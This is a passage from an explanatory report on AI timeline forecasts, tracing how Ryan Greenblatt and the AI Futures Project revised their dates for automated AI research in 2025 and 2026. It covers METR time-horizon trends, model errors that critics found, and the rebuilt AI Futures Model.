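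He expects the second step to be long mainly because METR's tasks are easier than the job. METR's *Research Update* (2025), published the same month, offers some support. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, AI agents of early 2025 often wrote working code that was unusable as it stood because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. Automated scoring, which mainly checks whether code works, misses most of these faults. Greenblatt later added that METR compares AI with good engineers, whereas full automation requires beating the best engineers at the hardest tasks. In his experience, AI often takes more than a year to get from the first level to the second.

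The two later steps are also linked. If AI automates research engineering soon after it can do one-month tasks, the likeliest explanation is that research engineering was surprisingly easy. The research skills AI still lacked would then make up more of the problem, so the last step would take longer. The last step also affects the length of the window, because during it AI can carry out alignment experiments but still needs people to choose and interpret them. Greenblatt estimates that this step will last between a few months and a year and a half.

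### After GPT-5, later dates

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance of full automation by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. The first reasoning models, which companies trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step, had appeared a few months earlier. He thought much more of this training, together with larger training runs, might produce very fast progress, perhaps a 50% horizon of eight hours by August.

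GPT-5's horizon in August was about 2.3 hours on the version of METR's suite then in use. That was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours, or ten months of progress at Greenblatt's expected rate. Horizons had still grown faster in 2025 than in earlier years, but the data were consistent with one jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by growth nearer the historical rate. None of the larger training runs had produced a dramatic improvement. Greenblatt suspected that GPT-5 did not use a much better pretrained model (the product of initial training on large amounts of text), and he took this as a sign that OpenAI saw weak returns from making that stage bigger.

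He therefore cut his probabilities to about 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. The 2029 figure fell much more because it had depended on very fast progress that did not happen. He gave AI about a 25% chance of doing one-month tasks by the start of 2028, and thought that even then it would probably not get through both remaining steps within a year. If "probably not" means a chance below one half, that route contributes less than 12.5 percentage points to his 15%, and the rest has to come from scenarios that don't follow his usual sequence. He said that most paths to full automation before 2028 now seemed to require a large breakthrough.

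The 2033 probability fell by only five points because the same evidence also supported steady progress. If AI had improved on trend or slightly above it, a plateau soon after GPT-4 was less likely and an eight-year extrapolation was more believable. Greenblatt thought this did not fully make up for the lower probability of fast scenarios.

One reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run and to match its competitors rather than to be the best model it could build. The objection has some merit, because METR later raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, and the following winter's models were well above Greenblatt's expectations. But he had based his argument on most of a year of releases as well as GPT-5, and the jump he had thought possible by August hadn't come.

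Greenblatt later said that his forecast for full automation had moved about two years later over the course of 2025. His median went from January 2032 to January 2034, and the date by which he saw a 25% chance went from July 2028 to July 2030. He had partly reconstructed the start-of-year figures, which are slightly earlier than those in the August post. With either set of figures, the revision added to the lead time, but he included no new estimate of when the window would close, so it is unclear from the revision whether the window would be wider.

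### The disagreement with Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected earlier dates than Greenblatt, who traced most of the difference to two of the inputs, one of which was superexponential growth. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that such growth would cut the average doubling time to half of Greenblatt's 170 days in the period before AI reached one-month tasks at 80% reliability. Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%. At 85 days, nine doublings take 2.1 years instead of 4.2, so AI would reach one-month tasks around September 2027.

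Greenblatt expected superexponential growth eventually, but he doubted that it would matter much for tasks shorter than a month because a plain exponential still fitted the data well after a good number of doublings. He also argued that people need much the same skills for a project of a few months as for one of a few years, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for several months. Full generality therefore seems to begin at tasks of a few months for humans, and he expected it to begin at longer tasks for AI.

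They also disagreed about how long AI would take to get from one-month benchmark tasks to automated research engineering. Greenblatt thought it would probably take more than a year, with a median of about two years, even with AI's help and some superexponential growth. This disagreement was harder to settle because the evidence would come mostly from systems that did not exist yet. Evidence on superexponential growth could arrive at any time, and in early 2026 Greenblatt thought some had already arrived.

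### A 6% chance of Anthropic's forecast

In a submission to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Greenblatt gave this prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He took powerful AI to mean systems that could automate AI R&D, most remote scientific research and the large majority of remote office jobs, which is a stricter standard than full automation of AI R&D alone.

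Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what someone who believed its forecast should expect in the meantime. He took the events of the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened the remaining time to 60% of its length, and counted back from March 2027.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | usually completes tasks of about 1.5 hours |
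| March 2026 | 1.8 times | usually completes tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | usually completes tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | much faster than humans | automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | much faster than humans | automates all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | much faster than humans | is "powerful AI" |

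Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower. In his median forecast, December 2026 would roughly match the March row, with engineers working 1.75 times faster and AI usually completing tasks nearly a day long. METR's trend implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt halved METR's 50% figures to estimate the horizon on real tasks inside AI companies, where the work is messier.

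Greenblatt thought AI would probably speed up its own development enough to beat the trend, but only once systems were more capable, so he did not think this would easily make Anthropic's forecast come true. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. In *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* he had put a 15% chance on AI limited to eight-hour tasks more than doubling the overall rate of progress. Superexponential growth could not easily make the forecast come true either, because it would have had to take hold almost completely within the next two doublings. He thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in automated software engineering happened about once a decade.

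Greenblatt had more sympathy for a less formal argument that another 18 months might be enough to automate software engineering, since AI could barely do it as an agent 18 months earlier and was now fairly good at it. The time-horizon trend was young and partly a product of hindsight, because researchers had looked for a measure that gave a straight line. This made him more uncertain, and he gave more weight to very fast progress than the trend alone would justify.

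He also stated in advance how progress in 2026 would change his forecast. If AI progress matched his expectations, he would move his dates slightly later. If it was faster than he expected but slower than Anthropic's path, he would move them earlier. If it kept pace with Anthropic's path through June, he would give full AI R&D automation a 20% chance by early 2027 and move his median to around mid-2029.

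METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and, by May, at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates are uncertain, but they put AI at least seven months ahead of Greenblatt's median forecast, which had projected this level for December.

### Software tasks that are cheap to check

In February and March 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He published the new forecast in April, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering).

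Part of the reason was that new models kept beating his expectations. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat them by a wide margin, which he could have attributed to ordinary variation, but Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations he had already raised. He now estimated METR's doubling time over 2025 at about 107 days (3.5 months), compared with the 170 days he had predicted in August. He also expected companies to increase training compute substantially in 2026, so he thought progress would be faster than in 2025 rather than a bit slower.

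Greenblatt was more surprised by how well AI did on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas that aren't already on the internet. One example is writing a program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing one, because an agent can run both and compare the results. He estimated that the 50% time horizon of publicly available models on such tasks was already between a month and several years, if a company spent about as much on the AI as on a human doing the same work. He had expected this horizon to be about four times the one on METR's suite, but he now put it at around 20 times and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible.

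A single model can therefore have very different horizons depending on the work. If METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is roughly right, a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, while the factor of four that Greenblatt had expected gives a little over one week. He thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, which would make them four to six hours.

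Greenblatt based the estimate partly on demonstrations. Claude had written a compiler for the C programming language almost entirely by itself. He had also set agents to work on two software projects he chose, each of which would take 3 to 30 person-years, using a scaffold, which is software that divides work among AI agents and passes instructions and notes between them. The agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. One result came close to beating a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative. Both had poor code. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and had to remind the agents to keep going and to tidy up.

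People disagree about how much human work such demonstrations replace. One commenter under the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* cited a critique of the C compiler, according to which it was more than 100,000 times slower than an established compiler and had skipped or copied the hard parts. Greenblatt replied that Anthropic had been open about the main limitations and that he still thought the compiler represented about a year of one person's work. The commenter was willing to grant a month or more, so the two estimates differ by a factor of roughly ten, or more than three doublings.

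### Why self-checking lengthens the horizon

An agent that can write tests for its own work doesn't need to get everything right the first time. It can run the tests, see what fails, fix it and start again, and a bad decision costs time without ruining the project. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in each hour's worth of human work, and that any mistake left uncorrected spoils the result. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then

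0.95^*t*

which falls to one half at about 13.5 hours. Now suppose that its tests catch 95% of the mistakes and that it fixes every one they catch. The chance of a lasting mistake falls to 0.25% an hour, and the 50% horizon rises to about 277 hours, roughly 20 times as long.

Catching 97.5% of mistakes instead of 95% would double the horizon again, and catching 98.75% would double it once more, so each doubling needs half as large an improvement as the last. An agent that caught every mistake would have no limit on its horizon. Greenblatt thinks AI is already well into this superexponential growth on tasks that are easy to check. The growth began somewhat earlier than his median expectation. This also changed his forecasts for other work, because he now had a real example of something he had previously only argued for.

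Easy checking also helps companies train their models, since reinforcement learning requires scoring each attempt. Greenblatt tried to separate this from the benefit of self-checking by considering tasks that a company can score during training but that the AI can't easily check while it works. He found AI much worse at these than at tasks it can check itself, and only somewhat better at them than at tasks nobody can score easily. This suggests most of the advantage comes from checking during the work. If so, companies can't reproduce the result in other fields just by building more training tasks.

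The simple model treats mistakes as independent, which would make the 90% horizon 6.6 times shorter than the 50% one. Greenblatt expected a far bigger difference by the end of 2026, with a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days. A commenter suggested that some tasks contain a trap, a part that needs an idea or good judgement, and that an AI fails at it however long it tries. Greenblatt broadly agreed. A 50% horizon of several years would then mean that about half of such projects have no trap the AI can't get past, so a company still couldn't hand over several years of work and count on a good result.

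Another commenter questioned the measure itself, arguing that a huge team could probably also rebuild an existing program even if each person spent only a few days on the project, knew little about the rest of it, and left after fixing one failing test. On that view, the agents succeed mainly because the work divides easily, and their real horizon might be a few days or a week. Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely under the commenter's definition. But he replied that a one-week horizon would matter much more if defined that way, because companies could still apply large amounts of AI labour to any research that divides well.

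In the commenter's picture, AI makes progress mostly through work that people have divided up for it, so humans stay closely involved until later, and dangerous behaviour probably becomes a concern later too. More of the useful period would then come before the most dangerous systems. The commenter did not think this implied much later dates, though, and guessed that AI could outperform humans on remote projects within two to four years.

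### How much of AI research is like this

Greenblatt wrote that, by default, little current AI research consists of tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check. In one such task, an agent writes a fast version of an experiment from a precise specification and compares it with a slow version known to work. Others are building internal tools and testing prompts against a good benchmark. But a change to a large training run may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it helped, and many smaller experiments need judgement to design or interpret. He was unsure about work such as building training environments for reinforcement learning, where faults are hard to spot and may not matter.

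In Greenblatt's own trials, the set-up that produced months of progress on ordinary software did the equivalent of between a few days and a little over a week of a strong professional's work on an AI research task. The task was to improve something that others had already optimised well. The agents had few good ideas, chose badly among them and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt had used the same scaffold to automate small safety research projects, where poor judgement was also the biggest obstacle.

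So he expected AI that excelled at cheap-to-check work to speed up AI research moderately, until companies ran into some other limit. To remove that limit entirely, AI would need the research taste of top experts, meaning their ability to make good use of expensive experiments. He thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of progress. But he also understood that much of the progress in AI comes from fairly routine research. Very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up that progress a lot, and AI might become like them after moderate improvements, with people still supplying the ideas.

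He listed other evidence against earlier dates. He thought better scaffolds would improve results on METR's suite somewhat, but that the models had real limitations on the tasks they still failed. Taste and judgement were improving much more slowly than general agentic ability. He thought they depended mainly on pretraining, except in areas where companies had done a lot of reinforcement learning, and pretraining had been advancing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He had also watched agents do many stupid things during research projects, though he suspected that bad training incentives caused some of this apparent stupidity.

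Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same successes. One argued that AI had done very hard tasks by applying many simple patterns, without much general intelligence, so success at such tasks was weaker evidence of progress towards automated research than it had once seemed. Another thought that current AI would speed up only discoveries that were already within reach. An advance due in 2029 might come in 2028, but one due in 2035 would hardly move. That would make the earliest dates in a forecast earlier but barely change its median.

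A newer trend line cannot explain most of Greenblatt's revision. A reader of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) calculated that an 80% horizon that doubles every 125 days would reach one-month tasks in February 2029. That is only about six months earlier than the August 2025 calculation, and Greenblatt's median had moved by much more. He answered that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI and an earlier start to superexponential growth. His revision depended heavily on how progress would speed up. The best evidence for that came from a kind of task that makes up only a small part of AI research.

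### The milestones of April 2026

Greenblatt's April forecasts covered several milestones. One was AI R&D parity, a term he took from Cotra. Another was parity in everything needed to maintain and improve AI and to win wars, including mining, manufacturing and weapons design. He also forecast the Automated Coder and TED-AI so readers could compare his dates with the AI Futures Project's.

| Milestone | Chance by the end of 2028 | Median |
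|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | higher than for parity | close to but earlier than Lifland's, which was mid-2030 |
| AI R&D parity | 30% | early 2031 |
| Full AI R&D automation | about 26% | later than parity |
| TED-AI | lower than for parity | about 3.5 years after parity's, so around mid-2034 |
| Parity in the AI supply chain and in war | lower than for parity in AI R&D | late 2034 |

The last two medians are close together even though the milestones are different. Parity in manufacturing and war requires large numbers of robots, which TED-AI does not, but the AI controlling those robots can be less capable than TED-AI. If progress is slow, the robot milestone may come first. The dates allow for ordinary regulation but mostly not for aggressive government action to slow AI. Subtracting the medians does not give the length of the window, since Greenblatt expected the time from AI R&D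 parity to TED-AI to be about half the difference between them. Cotra's medians were earlier, at early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for a version of the supply-chain milestone that excludes war.

Parity and full automation are easy to confuse because both are defined by what would happen if a company lost its researchers. At parity, the loss would still slow the company, but less than going back to the AI of 2020 would. At full automation, it would slow the company by only about 5%. Greenblatt's earlier forecasts were for full automation, so his previous 15% is comparable to the 26% figure, not the 30%.

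| Date of forecast | Full automation by the end of 2028 | Time left until then |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 4 years |
| August 2025 | 15% | about 3.4 years |
| April 2026 | about 26% | about 2.7 years |

The April revision returned his probability almost exactly to its level at the start of 2025. But 15 months had passed, so anyone preparing for an early opening had about a third less time than when he first gave that figure.

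Redwood Research published these numbers with a warning that they were unstable. Greenblatt had moved towards later dates in the week before the post, just by thinking more about the question. Under *Q1 2026 timelines update* he had written that his median for full automation was about early 2031, with a 25% chance by mid-2028, and then corrected himself after looking more closely. By the April post, early 2031 was his median for parity, the easier milestone. He still gave precise figures because he expected rounding to make his forecasts slightly worse. A reader can reasonably take the near-doubling seriously and ignore differences of a few months or a few percentage points.

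Greenblatt's later work in 2026 was mostly about how much AI speeds up research. In a May post, he argued that full automation would probably bring a large speed-up even if AI research did not then accelerate itself without limit. This argument matters more for when the window closes than for when it opens. According to the title of another post, listed among the sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he would radically shorten his timelines if Claude Mythos had really made Anthropic's staff four times more productive.

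His own estimate was much lower. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from the AI Futures Project, cites a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI was speeding up the labour that goes into AI R&D by 1.7 times. In November 2025 he had expected AI to make engineers 1.75 times faster by the end of 2026. AI helps engineering more than the rest of that labour, so by August it was probably already speeding up engineers by about as much as he had forecast for December.

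## Why the AI 2027 authors moved their dates later in 2025

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also moved their forecasts later. Greenblatt lowered his probabilities because AI progress fell short of his fast scenarios, but Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their dates mostly because they and their critics found faults in the models behind AI 2027. The most important fault was that the models overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding.

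### The medians from mid-2024 to January 2026

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's medians for AGI, which here means roughly TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Median for AGI | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected earlier dates |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2032 | Early versions of the AI 2027 model, and better benchmark scores than he expected |
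| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | Unchanged since late 2022 |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | The "benchmarks and gaps" argument |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | The finished AI 2027 models |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to those models, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Greenblatt's move to later dates |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
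| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | First results from a rebuilt model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | The rebuilt model, which he trusted over his intuition |
| January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The rebuilt model, with adjustments |

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about three and a half years later in one year. In January 2025 he thought AGI was about two and a half years away, and a year later he thought it was almost five years away. Lifland's median moved four years earlier between mid-2024 and April 2025 and then later by about as much, so he began 2026 with roughly the same date as in mid-2024.

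AGI is closer to the end of the window for AI-assisted alignment research than to its start, so Lifland's forecasts of automated coding are a better guide to when the window opens. In April 2025 he expected the Superhuman Coder in 2030 and AGI a year later. By January 2026 he expected the Automated Coder in mid-2032 and AGI in January 2035. The gap between coding milestone and AGI had grown from one year to two and a half, partly because the Automated Coder is easier to build than the Superhuman Coder.

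### Extending the time-horizon trend

AI 2027 came with a technical supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), on when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. It used two models and included estimates from the forecasting company FutureSearch. Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR.

The simpler model extended METR's trend from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need. Lifland thought AI could automate large coding projects once it reliably did real tasks that take top engineers six months. Because METR's tasks were tidier and its testers less expert, he set the required horizon on METR's scale at ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.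 He pointed out that METR's human testers scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its measured horizon reached years.

Both forecasters gave a 10% probability to a trend that slows down and split the other 90% about evenly between steady exponential growth and superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Their median values give the following dates, without counting any help from AI.

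| | Jurkovic: 1.5 months needed | Lifland: 10 years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from 15 minutes | about 10 | about 16 |
| Each doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months (December 2028) | 73 months (April 2031) |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months (August 2027) | 37 months (April 2028) |

The time horizon Lifland requires for a superhuman coder is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference delays the superhuman coder by more than two years under steady growth, but by only eight months under superexponential growth. The shape of the growth curve therefore mattered more than the required horizon, even though the forecasters had almost no data on either.

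The model then added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as SC, and subtracted about one month because companies have better systems internally than they release. Finally, it shortened the remaining time because AI would help with AI research. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

With superexponential growth and Lifland's other median values, the trend and the two small adjustments put SC in about July 2028. The full model also included the assumed help from AI, which moved SC to January 2027. This removed about 18 months, or almost half of the wait from March 2025. Nobody had measured this help, and the worst errors turned out to be in this part of the model.

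### Counting the gaps after a benchmark

Lifland put more weight on the other model, which he and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps". Its first step used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, such as writing a training script or making code run faster. A program scores each attempt. They used five of the seven tasks and estimated when AI would average 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could score with eight hours per task. The best system at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6 when allowed several attempts. They fitted a curve to past scores, which suggested that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

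An AI with that score would still be some way from SC, because RE-Bench tasks are short, involve little code and come with a scoring function the agent can consult at any time. The forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
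| Large and complex code bases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The total overstates the wait because AI would speed up research as it crossed the gaps. But most of these estimates had very wide ranges, and several gaps could easily have taken years. Lifland's range for working without feedback ran from less than a month to almost four years. His median date for a superhuman coder in this model was December 2028, while Jurkovic's was in 2027 and FutureSearch's in 2032.

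In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch called the method clever and endorsed it, but got later dates because it thought most of the gaps were larger. It disagreed most about feedback. On RE-Bench, agents consulted the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. FutureSearch expected AI to have caught up with people in how often it needed feedback by the time it reached this gap. But it doubted that human-level general planning would arrive soon without easily obtained feedback, and it thought AI would also have to handle the unclear and changing wishes of dozens of people. In 2026, Greenblatt found that agents did very well on work they could check themselves and poorly on research they couldn't, which suggests FutureSearch was right to treat this gap as large.

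A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the forecast's method, arguing that people have poor intuitions about what a job requires and so tend to discover more gaps after AI has closed the ones they listed. One of the forecast's authors replied that it had usually been much more obvious that earlier benchmarks were far from the real goal, but conceded that people once made this mistake about chess. The row for "anything else" was meant to cover undiscovered gaps, but Lifland allowed only five and a half months for it, which is not much time for unknown problems.

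### Why Lifland's own date was 2030

Lifland's models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder (SC), but his all-things-considered median was 2030. He thought the models might rest on confused thinking or a poor framework, or leave out important factors. Other methods he consulted also tended to give later dates. Jurkovic settled on 2028 and FutureSearch on 2033, each a year later than the latest date from their models.

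Lifland's adjustment held up well. In December 2025 he wrote that 2030 now looked like a better estimate to him than the model's December 2028. However, he had not identified specific errors when he made the adjustment. He just expected a new and complicated model to contain some.

### Mistakes that critics found

The AI Futures Project offered to pay people who found errors in its work, and two critics soon earned $500 each. One of them, Peter Johnson, prompted Lifland to revise both models in May 2025. The revision moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

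Better treatment of diminishing returns to research accounted for most of the change, adding about 13 months to the time-horizon model's forecast and eight to the benchmarks-and-gaps model's. Lifland and Jurkovic had originally decided at the start of each simulated future whether growth would be superexponential. Lifland then made superexponential growth more likely to begin as horizons lengthened, since the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. This was the next largest change, adding five months to the time-horizon forecast. It took about one month off the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast, which applied the superexponential curve only from a later and more capable starting point.

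The other critic was a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. In June he published a very long examination of the forecast's 300 or so lines of code. His most consequential discovery was a bug in how the model estimated AI's help at intermediate stages. It assumed that AI already made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast and that SC would make it 8.5 times as fast. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end. Halfway to SC, that gives

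1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

but the code interpolated the whole multiplier instead, giving

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

When extended back to 2022, the faulty formula implied a multiplier of about 0.6, meaning that AI had slowed research that year. Jurkovic thought AI tools had in fact made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster in 2022 to 2024. Correcting the formula made the median date for SC about nine months later. Together with the earlier changes, this moved the time-horizon model's median to November 2029 and cut its probability of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

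Titotal also objected to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This curve therefore reaches infinity in the time that steady growth takes to double the horizon ten times. The date when it does so doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would reach infinity at the same time as one that could do 15 minutes. Titotal thought this showed that the authors had picked the curve without good reason. He also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data. They matched it almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

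The AI 2027 authors agreed that many curves fit the data, but replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the argument for faster doublings depends on how capable the AI already is. That answers the nanoseconds example, but it isn't evidence for the 10% figure, which remained a guess, although the May revision allowed for uncertainty about it.

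On smaller points, they conceded that a chart they had circulated did not represent the model's usual output and that one of their arguments for superexponential growth was mistaken. Companies were releasing models sooner after training them, which makes progress look faster than it is, but the forecasters had argued that true progress was therefore speeding up more than release dates suggested. Even so, they came to think that they should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than the 45% in Lifland's original forecast. Their later dates in 2025 therefore did not come from losing confidence in their most controversial assumption.

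### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The forecast's starting multiplier of 1.1 was also a guess. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial that measured a closely related quantity, AI's effect on how fast experienced programmers work. Its 16 developers had worked for years on large open-source projects and supplied 246 real tasks from them. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

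Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. That corresponds to a coding uplift of about 0.84, where 1 means no effect. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after finishing they still estimated that it had cut that time by 20%.

"Downlift", one of Lifland's two reasons for moving his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 that month, almost certainly refers to this result. The result could matter a lot because the intended version of the April formula makes the extra speed from AI grow in proportion to its starting value, so a small error about the present becomes a large one later. If AI's current multiplier for algorithmic progress were 1.02 instead of 1.1, the halfway value would fall from 1.87 to 1.39.

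The trial did not measure that multiplier directly. It had only sixteen developers, and they used tools from early 2025. They knew their projects extremely well and had high standards for code, which left less for AI to add. The finding about self-assessment probably applies more widely. In December the AI Futures Project considered that finding alongside a survey in which Anthropic's researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity, and concluded that the real effect was unclear but probably positive.

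### The December 2025 rebuild

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both April models with the AI Futures Model. The part that forecasts automated coding still extends METR's time-horizon trend, but it also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI's help with research, and superexponential growth in time horizons. The takeoff part covers what happens after coding is automated.

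The project ran the new model and the original, uncorrected April time-horizon model once each, with every input set to Lifland's median. The April model gave a date of January 2027 for SC, and the new model gave December 2031.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay to SC |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before SC arrives | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
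| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments becomes an input | 1 year |

The five-year delay is measured from the uncorrected model, so it already includes the 18 months from the May revision. It also depends on using superexponential growth in the April model. With steady exponential growth, that model gave September 2028, which reduces the delay to three and a quarter years.

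One of the two reasons for the two-year delay was a correction to how the April model handled diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled the rate of software research, software efficiency would permanently improve twice as fast. But easy improvements tend to come first, so each further gain takes more work.

For example, suppose a company has accumulated 100 units of research effort, and every doubling of that total doubles its software efficiency. Without AI, its researchers add 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years, so the total doubles each year. If AI doubles the effort added each year, they add 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 units instead, which brings the total to 300, 700, 1,500 and 3,100.

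| After | Doublings without AI | Doublings with AI, April assumption | Doublings with AI, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 years | 3 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 4 years | 4 | 8 | 5.0 |

With diminishing returns, AI puts the company about one year ahead and keeps it there, whereas under the April assumption the company gains another year every year. AI's contribution has to keep growing for software to keep improving at twice the old rate. The authors had assumed otherwise in their model without realising it.

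The rest of the two-year shift came from lower estimates of how much AI helps on the way to a superhuman coder (SC). A bug that titotal found explained about half of the reduction in those estimates. The other half came from the choice of formula, which the authors now considered too optimistic even without the bug.

Treating computing power for experiments as a separate input also pushes the forecast later. In the April model, software progress depended only on labour, so faster coding led directly to faster research. But experiments also need computing power, as a reader of Cotra's 2022 forecast had objected. If waiting for hardware took up half of a project's time, even instantaneous coding would at most double its speed.

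### Better models or worse news?

The AI Futures Project judged that improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. Its breakdown of the delay supports this. The project attributed only 0.6 years to disappointing AI performance, specifically to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the April model's median path. That figure may be too high, since the calculation ignored Claude Opus 4.5's strong 50% time horizon. The forecasts for computing power and staff may also have drawn on recent news, but they concern money and hardware more than AI capabilities.

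So the five-year delay is weak evidence that AI progress slowed in 2025. It mainly shows that the original model miscalculated the consequences of its assumptions. Someone who had never believed that AI would nearly halve the time until SC had little reason to move their own forecast by close to five years.

The rebuilt model's forecast was still very sensitive to the assumed growth curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, which include superexponential growth, the model predicted the Automated Coder in about 2029. Switching to exponential growth moved the date to 2034, or to 2030 with the recent doubling time of about four months. The disputed choice of curve could therefore move the date by as much as the whole rebuild had.

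Lifland added a year and a half to the model's date for the Automated Coder to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for a shortage of training data, which the model did not treat as a separate limit. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He moved the model's AGI date a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made progress after automated coding too slow because it left out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy.

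The model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition. He still expected events to unfold roughly as in AI 2027, but a year or two later, and he found it hard to believe that automated coding was more than five years away after so much progress in the previous five. But he thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He used revenue as a rough check. AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and if that multiplied by 4.1 each year, it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

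He kept his distribution wide, giving about a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not have arrived in 2050. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift from a series of good studies, one every six months, but no such series existed. He also had private information that pointed towards earlier dates, and he expected his next revision to move earlier, which it did in April 2026.

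### How newspapers reported the change

Several newspapers described the new model as a retreat from a prediction that AI would destroy humanity in 2027. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, which also named articles in the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror.

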